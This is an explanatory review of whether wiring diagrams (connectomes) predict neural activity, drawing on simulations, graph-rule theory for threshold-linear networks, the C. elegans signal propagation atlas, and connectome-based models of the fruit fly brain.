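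Their alternative keeps the connections fixed. In their simulation, four motor neurons each drive one leg of a four-legged animal. One pair of control neurons makes them produce a gallop, and another pair makes them produce a trot. Each pair controls the motor neurons only while it fires in bursts. When it fires steadily, the motor neurons follow the other pair. Neuromodulation determines which pair bursts by adjusting some of the ion channels in each neuron. Fyon and colleagues built 200 networks with identical connections and synaptic strengths, using model stomatogastric neurons whose channel densities varied up to fivefold. All 200 networks switched from gallop to trot.

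This worked because the simulated neuromodulation was a feedback controller. It used each neuron's current properties to adjust the channels until the neuron reached its target, whereas a fixed adjustment would have affected different neurons differently. Someone who knew the wiring and the target gait could therefore have predicted the outcome without knowing the channel densities. The simulation shows that such a controller can work, but it doesn't establish whether any animal has one. If animals do regulate their neurons in a similar way, some of the detail missing from a wiring diagram will not matter for predicting normal behaviour.

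The wiring still mattered. When Fyon and colleagues used one control neuron per gait instead of a pair, the network did not settle into a regular gait in any of 20 runs from different starting states. They also argue from symmetry that this layout cannot produce a gallop, but one step of their proof holds only if a single variable describes each neuron's state. The simulated neurons have several, so the simulations are better evidence.

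### What a few recordings add

The predictions discussed so far use only the connectome, but biologists can usually record from some of the neurons as well. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how far a few recordings can make up for not knowing the properties of individual neurons.

The study simulated two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher stands for the animal. Its connections are fixed, and each unit has its own gain and bias. The student receives the teacher's connections but not its gains and biases. Training adjusts the student's gains and biases until the activity of some of its units matches that of the corresponding teacher units, which represent the recorded neurons. The test is whether the student's remaining units, which were not compared with the teacher's during training, also behave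 like the teacher's.

The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that the connectome often did not determine a network's dynamics, even when the network performed a specific task. Two networks with the same connections could do the same task through different activity. But when a "student" network with the same connections as a "teacher" network was also trained to match the recorded activity of a small number of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons came to agree with the teacher's too. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimension of the activity, not on the number of neurons. A student that also had to learn its connections could not infer the unrecorded activity.

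A simplified network shows why dimension is what counts. Suppose the weight from unit j to unit i is m_i n_j / N, so that a single pattern m describes how strongly each of the N units receives the network's output. If r_j is the firing of unit j, the internal levels follow

dx_i/dt = −x_i + m_i s(t), where s(t) = (1/N) Σ_j n_j r_j

Every unit receives the same signal s(t), scaled by its own m_i. Once the effect of the starting state has faded, the internal level of unit i is x_i(t) = m_i k(t), where k(t) is a smoothed version of s(t). The connectome supplies all the m_i, so recording one unit's level gives k(t), and multiplying k(t) by m_j gives the level of any other unit j, whether the network has 500 units or 50,000. If the weights consist of D such components, there are D unknown signals, and D suitably chosen recordings are enough to solve for them. Without the connectome, the m_j are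 unknown, and the other units' levels can't be calculated from the recording.

The simplified case also shows that recording some neurons is more informative than recording others. A unit with m_i near zero hardly responds to the shared signal, so noise would obscure whatever its recording revealed. The theory of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar likewise ranks neurons by how much recording them would improve the predictions. An experimenter could use this ranking to decide where to record next, which is close to the use that Bargmann defended for the worm's diagram. The simplified calculation does not give the firing of an unrecorded unit, because that depends on the unit's own gain and bias as well as its internal level.

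Two of the test cases used fruit fly connectomes. One covered the larva's motor neurons and the premotor neurons that drive them, and the other covered the adult's head-direction system, which tracks which way the fly is facing. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar report that recording a small number of neurons allowed them to infer the activity of the rest "well above chance", which is a weaker claim than accurate prediction. The teachers were also simulations built on the fly's wiring, so the student had the right connections and the right form of equation. In a real fly, the synapse counts contain errors, and neuromodulators can change the neurons between recordings. A few recordings may also not be enough for a whole brain, because its activity may have a high dimension. Even the "relatively few" strong components in the wiring of the fly's central brain could number in the thousands.

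Knowing the wiring also helps when the connection strengths are unknown. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish, whose true circuit the researchers knew because they had built it. They compared two models produced by an automated search. One had no information about the wiring, and the other had a list of which connections existed between two populations of neurons, without their strengths. The model with the list recovered the pattern of signs and strengths between the populations. The model without it largely missed these interactions and relied instead on false connections within the receiving population.

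The researchers then pushed both models into an extreme state to see how they would relax. The model constrained by the wiring closely followed the true circuit, while the unconstrained one oscillated in ways that the true circuit did not. A wiring diagram can therefore predict behaviour poorly on its own and still make recordings far more informative. Lappalainen and colleagues also start from the fly's wiring, but they fit the unknown properties to a visual task instead of to recordings.

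### When the graph is enough

For some networks, the diagram alone is enough to work out where the activity can settle. Curto and Morrison (2023), in *Graph Rules for Recurrent Neural Network Dynamics*, study a family of networks in which every unit inhibits every other at one of two strengths. They draw an arrow from unit j to unit i if j inhibits i weakly, with strength 1 − ε, and no arrow if j inhibits i strongly, with strength 1 + δ. An arrow represents an excitatory connection that partly offsets network-wide inhibition. Their standard values are ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.5, which give strengths of 0.75 and 1.5. All units are threshold-linear, with the same decay rate and the same outside drive.

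The two strengths lie on either side of the switch at w = 1. If two units have arrows in both directions, both stay active. If they have no arrows between them, they compete until only one is active. With a single arrow from unit 1 to unit 2, unit 2 always ends up as the only active one, so activity tends to follow the arrows. If three units have arrows in a ring, activity passes from each to the next in a repeating cycle. The graph can predict so much here because its arrows show which side of the switch each connection is on, which an ordinary wiring diagram does not.

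One of the rules concerns cliques, which are sets of units with arrows in both directions between every pair. A clique can be active with every other unit silent if and only if no unit outside the clique receives an arrow from all of the clique's members. Whenever this state exists, it is stable.

The proof is a short calculation. In a clique of m units with drive θ, each unit settles at the activity

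x = θ / (1 + (m − 1)(1 − ε))

An outside unit that receives arrows from all m members has a total input of +εx, which is positive, so the unit switches on and the clique cannot be active alone. Each missing arrow lowers the input by (ε + δ)x. With one missing, the total is already −δx, and the outside unit stays silent. The state is stable because small differences between clique members shrink at rate ε, by the same argument as for the two units. For a clique of three with the standard values and a drive of 1, each member settles at 0.4, and the input to an outside unit is as follows.

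| Arrows from the clique | Total input | Outside unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | +0.1 | Switches on |
| 2 | −0.2 | Silent |
| 1 | −0.5 | Silent |
| 0 | −0.8 | Silent |

The conclusion requires no simulation and holds for all permitted values of ε and δ (δ above zero, and ε between zero and δ/(δ + 1)). It also holds for a network of any size, as long as one checks every outside unit.

Other rules deal with activity that never settles. For instance, if no two units have arrows in both directions and every unit has at least one outgoing arrow, the network has no stable resting state. To predict what such a network does, Curto and Morrison look for core motifs, which are groups of units that would have only one resting state if isolated, with all members active. If that resting state is unstable, they expect a repeating or irregular pattern around it. They tested this on all 9,608 possible graphs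 of five units and correctly predicted the attractors of 9,586. In 19 of the 22 failures, a core motif had no matching attractor, and in the other three, the graph had no core motif.

The graph can come close to giving a full list of a small network's attractors, but which one the network reaches still depends on its starting state. Curto and Morrison ran one network of 100 units from four random starting states. One run was still irregular when the simulation ended. Another stayed irregular for a long time, then abruptly settled into a steady state with a clique of three units active. The other two ended in different repeating cycles.

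The details of a cycle can also be hard to predict from the graph. In one network of seven units, the activity repeats in the order 6, 3, 4, 5, 1, 7. Unit 2 drops out, even though it receives three arrows, more than units 3 and 5, which stay in the cycle. The graph determines this sequence, since nothing else differs between the units, but Curto and Morrison know of no rule that would have predicted it.

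Predicting a network's behaviour can require the full graph, not just local statistics such as the number of connections each unit has. Simons Foundation's *Simple Networks Generate Complex Dynamics* describes two of Curto's networks in which each unit has the same numbers of incoming and outgoing connections as its counterpart in the other network. One always settles into a regular rhythm, while the other has four possible patterns, all chaotic. Statistics are much more informative about very large random networks because differences between individual units average out, which doesn't happen in a network of a few units.

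The graph rules are exact only for Curto and Morrison's idealised units. Curto told the Simons Foundation that she does not expect rules this simple to hold in any real neural circuit, and called the network "a toy model that's inspired by the brain". Some evidence suggests that the rules extend further. *Diverse mean-field dynamics of clustered, inhibition-stabilized Hawkes networks via combinatorial threshold-linear networks* (2025) applied them to networks of spiking neurons arranged in clusters, treating each cluster as one unit. The temporarily stable states of these networks corresponded to cliques of clusters that were not part of any larger clique. But these networks were simulated, with a known arrangement of clusters and strong inhibition, and a biologist would have to establish both features in a real circuit before using the rules on it.

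Even within the idealised family, the clique rule does not find every stable state. Curto, Morrison and Geneson had conjectured that listing the cliques without an outside target would give all the stable states. They proved this for networks of up to four units, and for larger networks of n units if δ is greater than (n² − n − 1)ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.25 and six units, δ would have to exceed about 9.7, far above the standard value of 0.5. *A six-neuron counterexample to the target-free clique conjecture* (2026) disproved the general claim, although the cliques that the rule identifies are still stable.

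If the weights can take any values, the rule can fail with three units. Geneson, who used GPT-5 to find the example, gives a network in which every unit has a drive of 1 and inhibits the others with these strengths:

| Inhibition | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On unit 1 | – | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| On unit 2 | 1.5 | – | 0.6 |
| On unit 3 | 0.33 | 1.5 | – |

Drawing an arrow wherever the strength is below 1 gives arrows in both directions between units 1 and 3, and one from unit 3 to unit 2. By the clique rule, the network should have two stable states, one with only unit 2 active and the other with units 1 and 3 active. The first is stable. But if only units 1 and 3 are active, they settle at 0.27 and 0.91, and unit 2's total input is 1 − (1.5 × 0.27) − (0.6 × 0.91), or about +0.05. Unit 2 therefore switches on, and the second stable state has all three units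 active. Geneson also proved that both stable states persist under any sufficiently small change to the weights, so the rule's failure does not depend on these exact values.

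## What does the worm's wiring diagram predict about its neurons?

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the first animal in which biologists could compare a complete wiring diagram with measurements of how neurons across most of the brain affect each other. The diagram dates from 1986, but the measurements are much more recent.

The diagram came from a project that Sydney Brenner began in Cambridge in the 1960s. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), Brenner wanted an animal simple enough that every synapse could be mapped, and he chose a worm one millimetre long. His colleagues cut worms into thousands of very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced each neuron from one photograph to the next. John White built a computer system for the tracing, but its 64 kilobytes of memory were not enough, so he and Eileen Southgate did it by hand with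 coloured pens. The work took 15 years from White's arrival in 1969. The finished diagram had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (electrical synapses) and 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles.

No single set of photographs covered the whole nervous system, so the diagram combines data from several animals. This is reasonable because the connections are much the same in every worm. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) reports that they are more than 75% reproducible. In the published version, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) filled a major gap in the map of the ventral nerve cord, but thought many gap junctions were probably still missing.

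The map soon helped to explain some behaviours. The structure of the motor neurons suggested that one set drives forward movement, another drives backward movement, and a few "command" neurons control which set is active. White, John Sulston and Martin Chalfie confirmed this by killing the different types of cell with a laser. Chalfie and Sulston also traced the circuit for gentle touch. Touch cells in the tail connect to the circuit for forward movement and those in the head to the circuit for backward movement, so the worm moves away from whatever touches it. After they killed the touch cells, the worm no longer reacted to a stroke with an eyebrow hair. In both cases, the shape and position of the cells, as well as their connections, gave clues to their function. Emmons writes that finding the circuits for other behaviours was less straightforward.

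### Activating one neuron at a time

Seung's defence in the 2012 debate was that the worm's neurons are hard to record from, but recording from them is now much easier. In 2021, a colour-coded map of cell types let researchers tell which neuron was which in recordings of the whole brain. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that the researchers compared these recordings with the connectome and found no correlation. However, they were recording spontaneous activity, so they could learn nothing about neurons that happened to be silent. Two neurons can also be active together because a third drives both, without either affecting the other.

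Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, avoided these problems by activating the neurons one at a time. They engineered worms whose neurons all carry a light-sensitive protein, coloured markers that identify the cell, and an indicator that glows more brightly when calcium rises in an active neuron. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a laser at a spot the size of one neuron for up to half a second, while a microscope recorded the other neurons twice a second. They recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each and averaged the responses across trials and animals. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, counting each direction separately. They measured some pairs once and others up to 59 times.

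Of these pairs, 1,310 (6%) met the criterion for a functional connection, which means that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by any route. The threshold was strict enough that only about 5% of the accepted pairs should be ones that would have appeared in recordings without any stimulation. A separate test identified pairs that could confidently be called functionally non-connected, but many of the other 94% passed neither test, so the data on them are inconclusive. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is only visible in a neuron that is already active.

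Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to have a functional connection, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between two neurons in the wiring diagram increased. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs had no functional connection, and the functionally connected pairs were on average 2.1 steps apart. Some of the directly wired pairs may be only weakly wired, since Randi and colleagues counted a pair as directly wired if even one synapse appeared in any of four mapped worms.

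### Predicting the responses from anatomy

A synapse count describes only the direct route between two neurons, but a signal can travel by many routes at once. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network to predict the responses its wiring should produce. They based the strength of each connection on the average synapse count in four mapped worms. They took its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from an earlier analysis of the neurons' gene expression for transmitters and receptors, and treated ambiguous cases as excitatory. For timescales and other cell properties, they used values common in worm modelling. They then injected current into one simulated neuron at a time and took the peak voltage change in each other neuron as the predicted response.

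The simulation predicted which pairs would respond strongly better than chance. Pairs with a predicted change of more than 0.1 volts tended to have larger measured responses than the rest, with a P value of 10^−88. With more than 20,000 pairs, even a slight tendency produces a tiny P value, so the P value doesn't show that the difference was large. Functionally connected pairs were also more likely than non-connected ones to have a large predicted response.

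Predicting the size of the responses went much worse. Randi and colleagues fitted a line through the origin, measured response = m × predicted response, with the value of m that fits best. The usual measure of such a fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the measured response of a pair, ŷ is the response that the line predicts for it, and ȳ is the average measured response. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and guessing the average for every pair gives 0. The anatomical model's R² was below zero, so its squared errors were larger than those of someone who knew only the average response and ignored the wiring.

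A model with a negative R² can still be informative. Suppose the measured responses of three pairs are 1, 1 and 2, and the model predicts 0, 0 and 1. It correctly identifies the strongest pair. But the best line through the origin has m = 2 and predicts 0, 0 and 2, for a total squared error of 2, while guessing the average (4/3) for every pair gives an error of 2/3. R² is therefore 1 − 2/(2/3) = −2. It is negative because the pairs with a predicted response of zero do respond. Randi and colleagues saw the same thing in the worm, where some pairs with almost no predicted response had large measured ones.

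The predictions may have failed because the assumed strengths and signs of the connections were wrong. For example, the neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but in practice excites it by releasing a peptide. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to the measured responses, without adding any connections absent from the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor, even though the model had been fitted to the data it was supposed to predict.

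### Signals that bypass the wiring

Neurons can also signal in a way that the wiring diagram omits, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells with which they have no synapse. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that neurons store in packets called dense-core vesicles. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* lack a protein that helps release the packets. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 of these worms and found proportionally fewer functional connections than in normal worms. The anatomical model also fitted the mutants better than normal worms, although still poorly.

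The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing synapses, but many neurons responded when the laser activated it. The model predicted no response in three of these neuron types, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants, and all three have receptors for peptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of the four mapped worms. The evidence for RID is slightly weaker than for other neurons because RID is too dim for the tracking software, so Randi and colleagues had to include trials in which they could not confirm that the laser had activated it.

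They then searched the whole atlas for pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but non-connected in the mutants, and found 53. That count is a poor guide to how common such signalling is, because a pair had to pass a strict test in both kinds of worm, and the search would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses. Some of these signals took less than a second. Neuropeptides are better known for slowly changing how excitable neurons are, which a modeller can treat as a background setting, but a peptide that drives another neuron within a second acts more like a connection missing from the wiring diagram.

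Biologists can map such connections too, though not with an electron microscope. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) made their draft map of the worm's neuropeptide signalling by working out which neurons produce each peptide and which have a receptor for it. The Transmitter reports that the average neuron has more peptide connections than synaptic ones. The map predicted that the neuron type AVD would be a main hub, and AVD did turn up often among the 53 pairs.

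Randi and colleagues also tested how well the wiring predicts spontaneous activity. They recorded worms without the light-sensitive protein and calculated how closely each pair of neurons fluctuated together. Synapse counts alone predicted these correlations poorly, the anatomical simulation did somewhat better, and a simulation built directly from the measured responses did best. This last simulation performed markedly better when Randi and colleagues drove only six neurons, chosen to give the best agreement, so its lead over the anatomical simulation is a little less impressive.

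### How much the experiment could have missed

The worms in these experiments were awake, but a drug paralysed their muscles and tiny beads held them in place. Before they were immobilised, these engineered worms crawled at an average of 0.02 mm per second, compared with 0.15 mm per second for ordinary worms, and their neurons may also signal differently. The atlas describes the effect of activating one neuron at a time, so it does not show what happens when two neurons fire together and one blocks the other's effect.

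Averaging over trials hides the variation between them. The same stimulation often produced a response in one trial and none in another, and sometimes the sign of the response changed. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* argues that maps averaged over trials help explain the general role of a group of neurons, but not how behaviour changes over seconds or minutes. This variation also limits how well any model can score, since no model can predict noise.

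The test also evaluated the wiring and the simulation together, so if the assumed timescales or cell properties were wrong, the simulation would have failed even with a perfect wiring diagram. Randi and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that some mismatches do not depend on the simulation, such as the strong effects of RID and the directly wired pairs with no functional connection.

### Groups and hubs

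Even if the wiring predicts individual responses poorly, it might still show how the neurons are organised. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, tested this by sorting the 188 head neurons into groups with similar connections, once using the wiring and once using the atlas. They found 20 groups in the wiring and six in the atlas. The two groupings had an agreement score of 0.105, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means they are identical.

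The only clear match between the wiring network and the functional network was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. The two networks also had mostly different hubs, sharing only AVEL and AVER, a pair of neurons involved in backward movement. A neuron's number of wired partners was only weakly correlated (0.22) with its number of functional partners. The wiring runs mainly from sensory neurons through intermediate neurons to motor neurons, but the measured signals showed no clear tendency to flow this way.

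Uneven sampling may account for some of the mismatch. The number of functional partners a neuron had was strongly correlated (0.71) with how often the experimenters had observed it, but Dvali and colleagues found that uneven sampling could not fully explain which neurons were hubs. A more basic reason the two networks might differ is that the wiring diagram contains only direct connections, while the atlas contains the combined effect of all routes. A model that adds up these routes is therefore a fairer test of the wiring than a comparison of the two maps.

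### Adding recorded activity

Three later models use the wiring in different ways. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) simulates the network without fitting it to recordings. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) models 15 neurons that control forward and backward movement. The preprint *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (Creamer, Leifer and Pillow) fits a model to the kind of recordings that Randi and colleagues made.

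| Model | From the wiring | Assumed or from other biology | From recorded activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randi and colleagues, before refitting | Connections and their strengths | Signs, cell properties | Nothing |
| Sar and colleagues | Connections and their strengths | Signs, cell properties | Nothing |
| Morrison and Young | Which connections exist, relative strengths of gap junctions | General form of each neuron's response | Signs and strengths of chemical synapses, each neuron's bias, timescale, activity of 112 input neurons |
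| Creamer, Leifer and Pillow | Which connections exist | Linear dynamics | Signs and strengths of connections |

Sar and colleagues simulated 279 neurons with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. They stimulated individual neurons until the network oscillated, and grouped neurons whose simulated voltages rose and fell together. The circuits for forward and backward movement fell largely into separate groups, while the sensory circuits were spread over several. Sar and colleagues call these correlations "functional connectivity", although they were simulated rather than measured. The atlas only partly supports the simulated groups. Dvali and colleagues found all but one of the command neurons for movement in a single group, but that group also included most of the worm's main chemical sensors. The comparison is loose because the two studies formed their groups from different quantities.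 Gap junctions largely determined the simulated groups, which is a concern because Varshney and colleagues thought these were the connections most likely to be missing from the map.

Morrison and Young's model does reproduce a behaviour-related pattern, the irregular switching of the worm's neurons between forward and backward states. Its equation for each of the 15 neurons is

τ dx_i/dt = f_i(x_i) + β Σ_j W_ij (x_j − x_i) + Σ_j A_ij max(0, x_j)

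Here x_i is the neuron's calcium level. The function f_i gives an isolated neuron with no bias two stable levels, one low and one high. W holds the strengths of the gap junctions, which pull connected neurons towards the same level, and A holds the strengths of the chemical synapses, which act only when the sending neuron is above its average activity. Morrison and Young took W from the connectome and set A to zero wherever there is no synapse. They estimated the other entries of A from 22 whole-brain recordings.

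The model also receives the recorded activity of 112 other neurons as input, so it does not predict the switching from the wiring alone. In the worm, many of these input neurons receive signals back from the 15 that the model simulates, so their recorded activity may already contain information about when the worm switched. The model is better suited to identifying which inputs push the network towards forward or backward movement than to predicting the worm's movements from its connections.

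Creamer, Leifer and Pillow's result is the strongest so far. In a linear model, the activity at one moment is a weighted sum of the activity just before, plus input and noise:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t) + noise

In the model, A_ij, the weight of neuron j's effect on neuron i, can differ from zero only if the connectome has a synapse from neuron j to neuron i. The model can still predict effects between neurons that aren't directly connected. If neuron 1 affects neuron 2 with weight 0.5, and neuron 2 affects neuron 3 with weight 0.4, then one unit of activity in neuron 1 produces 0.2 units in neuron 3 two steps later. Adding up the effects along routes of every length gives the total response.

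In worms not used for fitting, the model's predictions matched the neurons' responses 92% as well as responses in different worms matched each other. For instance, if the score were a correlation, and responses in different worms correlated at 0.5, the model would reach 0.46. Models with the same number of connections in shuffled positions did much worse, so the success depended on the worm's actual wiring and not just on having few connections to fit. Adding connections beyond those in the connectome did not improve the predictions.

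This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that agreement stayed poor after refitting the strengths and signs. But Randi and colleagues refitted a different model, with assumed timescales and cell properties, and did not account for how reproducible the data were when scoring it. Much of the earlier failure may therefore have come from the model's assumptions and measurement noise, and less from signals that bypass the wiring.

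Those signals could still matter more than the 92% suggests. Most neurons in the worm's head are only a few connections apart, so a fitted model can sometimes imitate a peptide signal by strengthening a wired route between the same two cells. Creamer told The Transmitter that signalling outside synapses may be very important for individual connections even if it accounts for little of the total, and that differences between animals may lead researchers to underestimate it. Hannes Buelow, who was not involved in the work, said it is unclear where in the model the causal effects come from, and suggested testing it on a well-understood part of the nervous system, such as the sensory circuits.

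The worm's wiring diagram is a good guide to which neurons are likely to affect each other, and it greatly improves a model that also learns from recordings. It has not been enough to predict how large the effects are. The model that came close had to learn the sign and strength of every connection from experiments in which researchers had already activated the neurons and measured the responses.

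## How well do models built from the fly's wiring diagram predict its neurons?

Several groups have tried to predict the activity of neurons in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* without the recordings that the best worm model needed. The fly is good for testing such predictions because biologists can genetically modify a single type of neuron to respond to light, then use light to switch those neurons on or off in a living fly.

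The FlyWire Consortium's connectome of about 139,000 neurons, completed in 2023, covers a female fly's brain but leaves out the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, published September 2026) maps a male's brain and nerve cord together. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, and the preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), sorts them into 11,691 types. The types matter because modellers often assume that all cells of one type behave alike. According to *Connectomes*, independent maps agree on most types, but when researchers searched the FlyWire brain for the types from an earlier partial map, they could not reliably find about a third of them.

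### Identical neurons and one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the female brain. Every neuron follows the same equations:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Here v_i is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g_i is the input it has recently received. Whenever neuron j fires, g_i jumps by

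w_ji = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The voltage moves towards V_rest + g_i with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, while g_i decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to V_rest.

A short calculation shows how strong a connection has to be in this model. If a resting neuron receives a single jump of size g, the solution is

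v − V_rest = (g/3)(e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

with t in milliseconds. This peaks at about 0.16g after 9 milliseconds. One spike through a connection of 10 synapses therefore raises the voltage by about 0.43 mV, far short of the 7 mV needed to fire. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make the neuron fire by itself, so most firing in the model requires several inputs close together in time.

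Shiu and colleagues assigned the signs using software predictions of each neuron's transmitter, treating neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. They took the remaining constants from earlier work on flies, except for the 0.275 mV per synapse, which they chose so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the mouthpart that a hungry fly extends when it tastes sugar.

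Because of this choice, sugar would be expected to activate MN9 in the model. A better test is whether the model correctly predicts which neurons link the sugar-sensing neurons to MN9. Even the strongest simulated sugar stimulus activated only 455 of the 127,400 neurons. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and activating eight of them made MN9 fire. In living flies, five of the ten are necessary for the response to sugar, and the model correctly predicted this for three of the five.

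Shiu and colleagues then activated 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region, one type at a time, in the model and in living flies.

| In the model | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MN9 fired | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 stayed silent | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 87% of them. Its predictions of extension are better evidence, because 10 of the 11 were correct, whereas 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two that cause extension.

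Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments, some of which were done before the model existed, and 91% agreed. Without the screen of 106 types, in which most answers were "no", 84% agreed.

Some of the correct predictions were new. For example, Ir94e taste neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work suggested that they attract flies to it. In the model, they inhibited MN9 instead. When the researchers activated these neurons in living flies, fewer flies extended the proboscis to weak sugar. The model also correctly predicted that strong activation of bitter-sensing neurons would abolish the response to strong sugar, but that strong activation of Ir94e neurons would not.

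The model also correctly predicted activity in the circuit for cleaning the antennae, which the researchers had not used to set the strength of a synapse. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, trigger cleaning, and both connect directly to a neuron called aBN1, JO-CE with 103 synapses and JO-F with 78. In the simulation, only JO-CE strongly activated aBN1, although the synapse counts alone would lead one to expect both groups to activate it. Imaging in living flies gave the same result as the simulation. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that probably inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference. Silencing those three neurons in the simulation let JO-F activate aBN1, but the researchers had not yet tried this in flies.

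The model's failures also have plausible explanations. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, although Phantom is probably inhibitory. It may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally suppresses the circuit. The model cannot reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also missed the importance of a cell type called Usnea. Blocking neuropeptide production in Usnea affected flies in the same way as silencing it, so Usnea may signal through neuropeptides, which bypass the wiring in the worm.

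Whether a connection was excitatory or inhibitory mattered more than its exact strength. Raising or lowering the strength of all synapses by 30%, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, still left 88% and 85% of the predictions correct. But when Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, the model's bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited feeding, and the screen's false positive rate rose from 1% to 16%. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, depending on the receiving cell, and nobody can yet predict its effect on each cell across the whole brain.

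Nearly all of these predictions are about whether a neuron responds or a behaviour occurs. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate and prefer to interpret broad differences between conditions.

### Training the model on what the circuit does

In some circuits, the neuron properties missing from the wiring diagram matter too much for a model to treat every cell as identical. The fly's motion-detecting circuit, for instance, depends on some signals arriving later than others, so Lappalainen and colleagues estimated the missing properties by training a model of the circuit to detect motion.

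They modelled 64 types of cell in the optic lobe, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eye. The lobe consists of hundreds of columns with nearly the same circuit in each, so they assembled one standard circuit from partial maps and repeated it across 721 columns. The result has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Each neuron's voltage follows

τ dV_i/dt = −V_i + Σ_j α σ N_ij max(0, V_j) + V_rest + e_i

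N_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, σ is the sign of the connection, and e_i is the light input, which is zero except in the photoreceptors. Training sets the time constant τ and resting voltage V_rest of each cell type, and the strength per synapse α for each pair of connected types. The model therefore has 734 trained parameters: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 strengths (one large cell type counts twice). A network of the same size with no known wiring would have more than two billion. Using the same circuit in every column would reduce this to about three million, and using the wiring diagram as well reduces it to 734.

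Lappalainen and colleagues trained the simulated circuit on short clips from an animated film. At each moment, a second network, the decoder, used the circuit's activity to estimate how each part of the image was moving. The decoder received only the current activity, so the circuit itself had to compare the present image with earlier ones. An automatic procedure adjusted the circuit's parameters and the decoder together to reduce the error in its estimates. Because different parameters might work equally well, they trained 50 models. They then compared the models with measurements from 26 published studies.

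Experiments had shown whether brightening or darkening excites each of 32 cell types. The median prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the model that did the task best was right for 30. The models also correctly identified the fly's main motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells, and correctly predicted that the cells supplying them do not detect direction. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes, one for each of four directions.

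To see how much the training contributed, Lappalainen and colleagues gave the same wiring random parameters. These untrained models were good at predicting whether brightening or darkening excites a cell, but poor at predicting which direction of motion it prefers. A cell's preference for light or dark depends largely on how many inhibitory steps separate it from the photoreceptors, which the signed wiring diagram shows. Its preference for direction depends on timing. In the trained models, a T4 cell receives fast excitation and delayed inhibition from slightly different parts of the image. An edge moving in the preferred direction reaches the excitatory part first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition earlier, so it largely cancels the excitation.

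Trained models without synapse counts could still predict that T4 and T5 neurons detect the direction of motion, but not which direction each subtype prefers. Models given only a list of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly.

Even together, the wiring and the task did not always determine a single answer. For the T4c subtype, which responds most strongly to upward motion in real flies, the models fell into three groups.

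| T4c cells in the model | Average task error |
| --- | --- |
| Prefer upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

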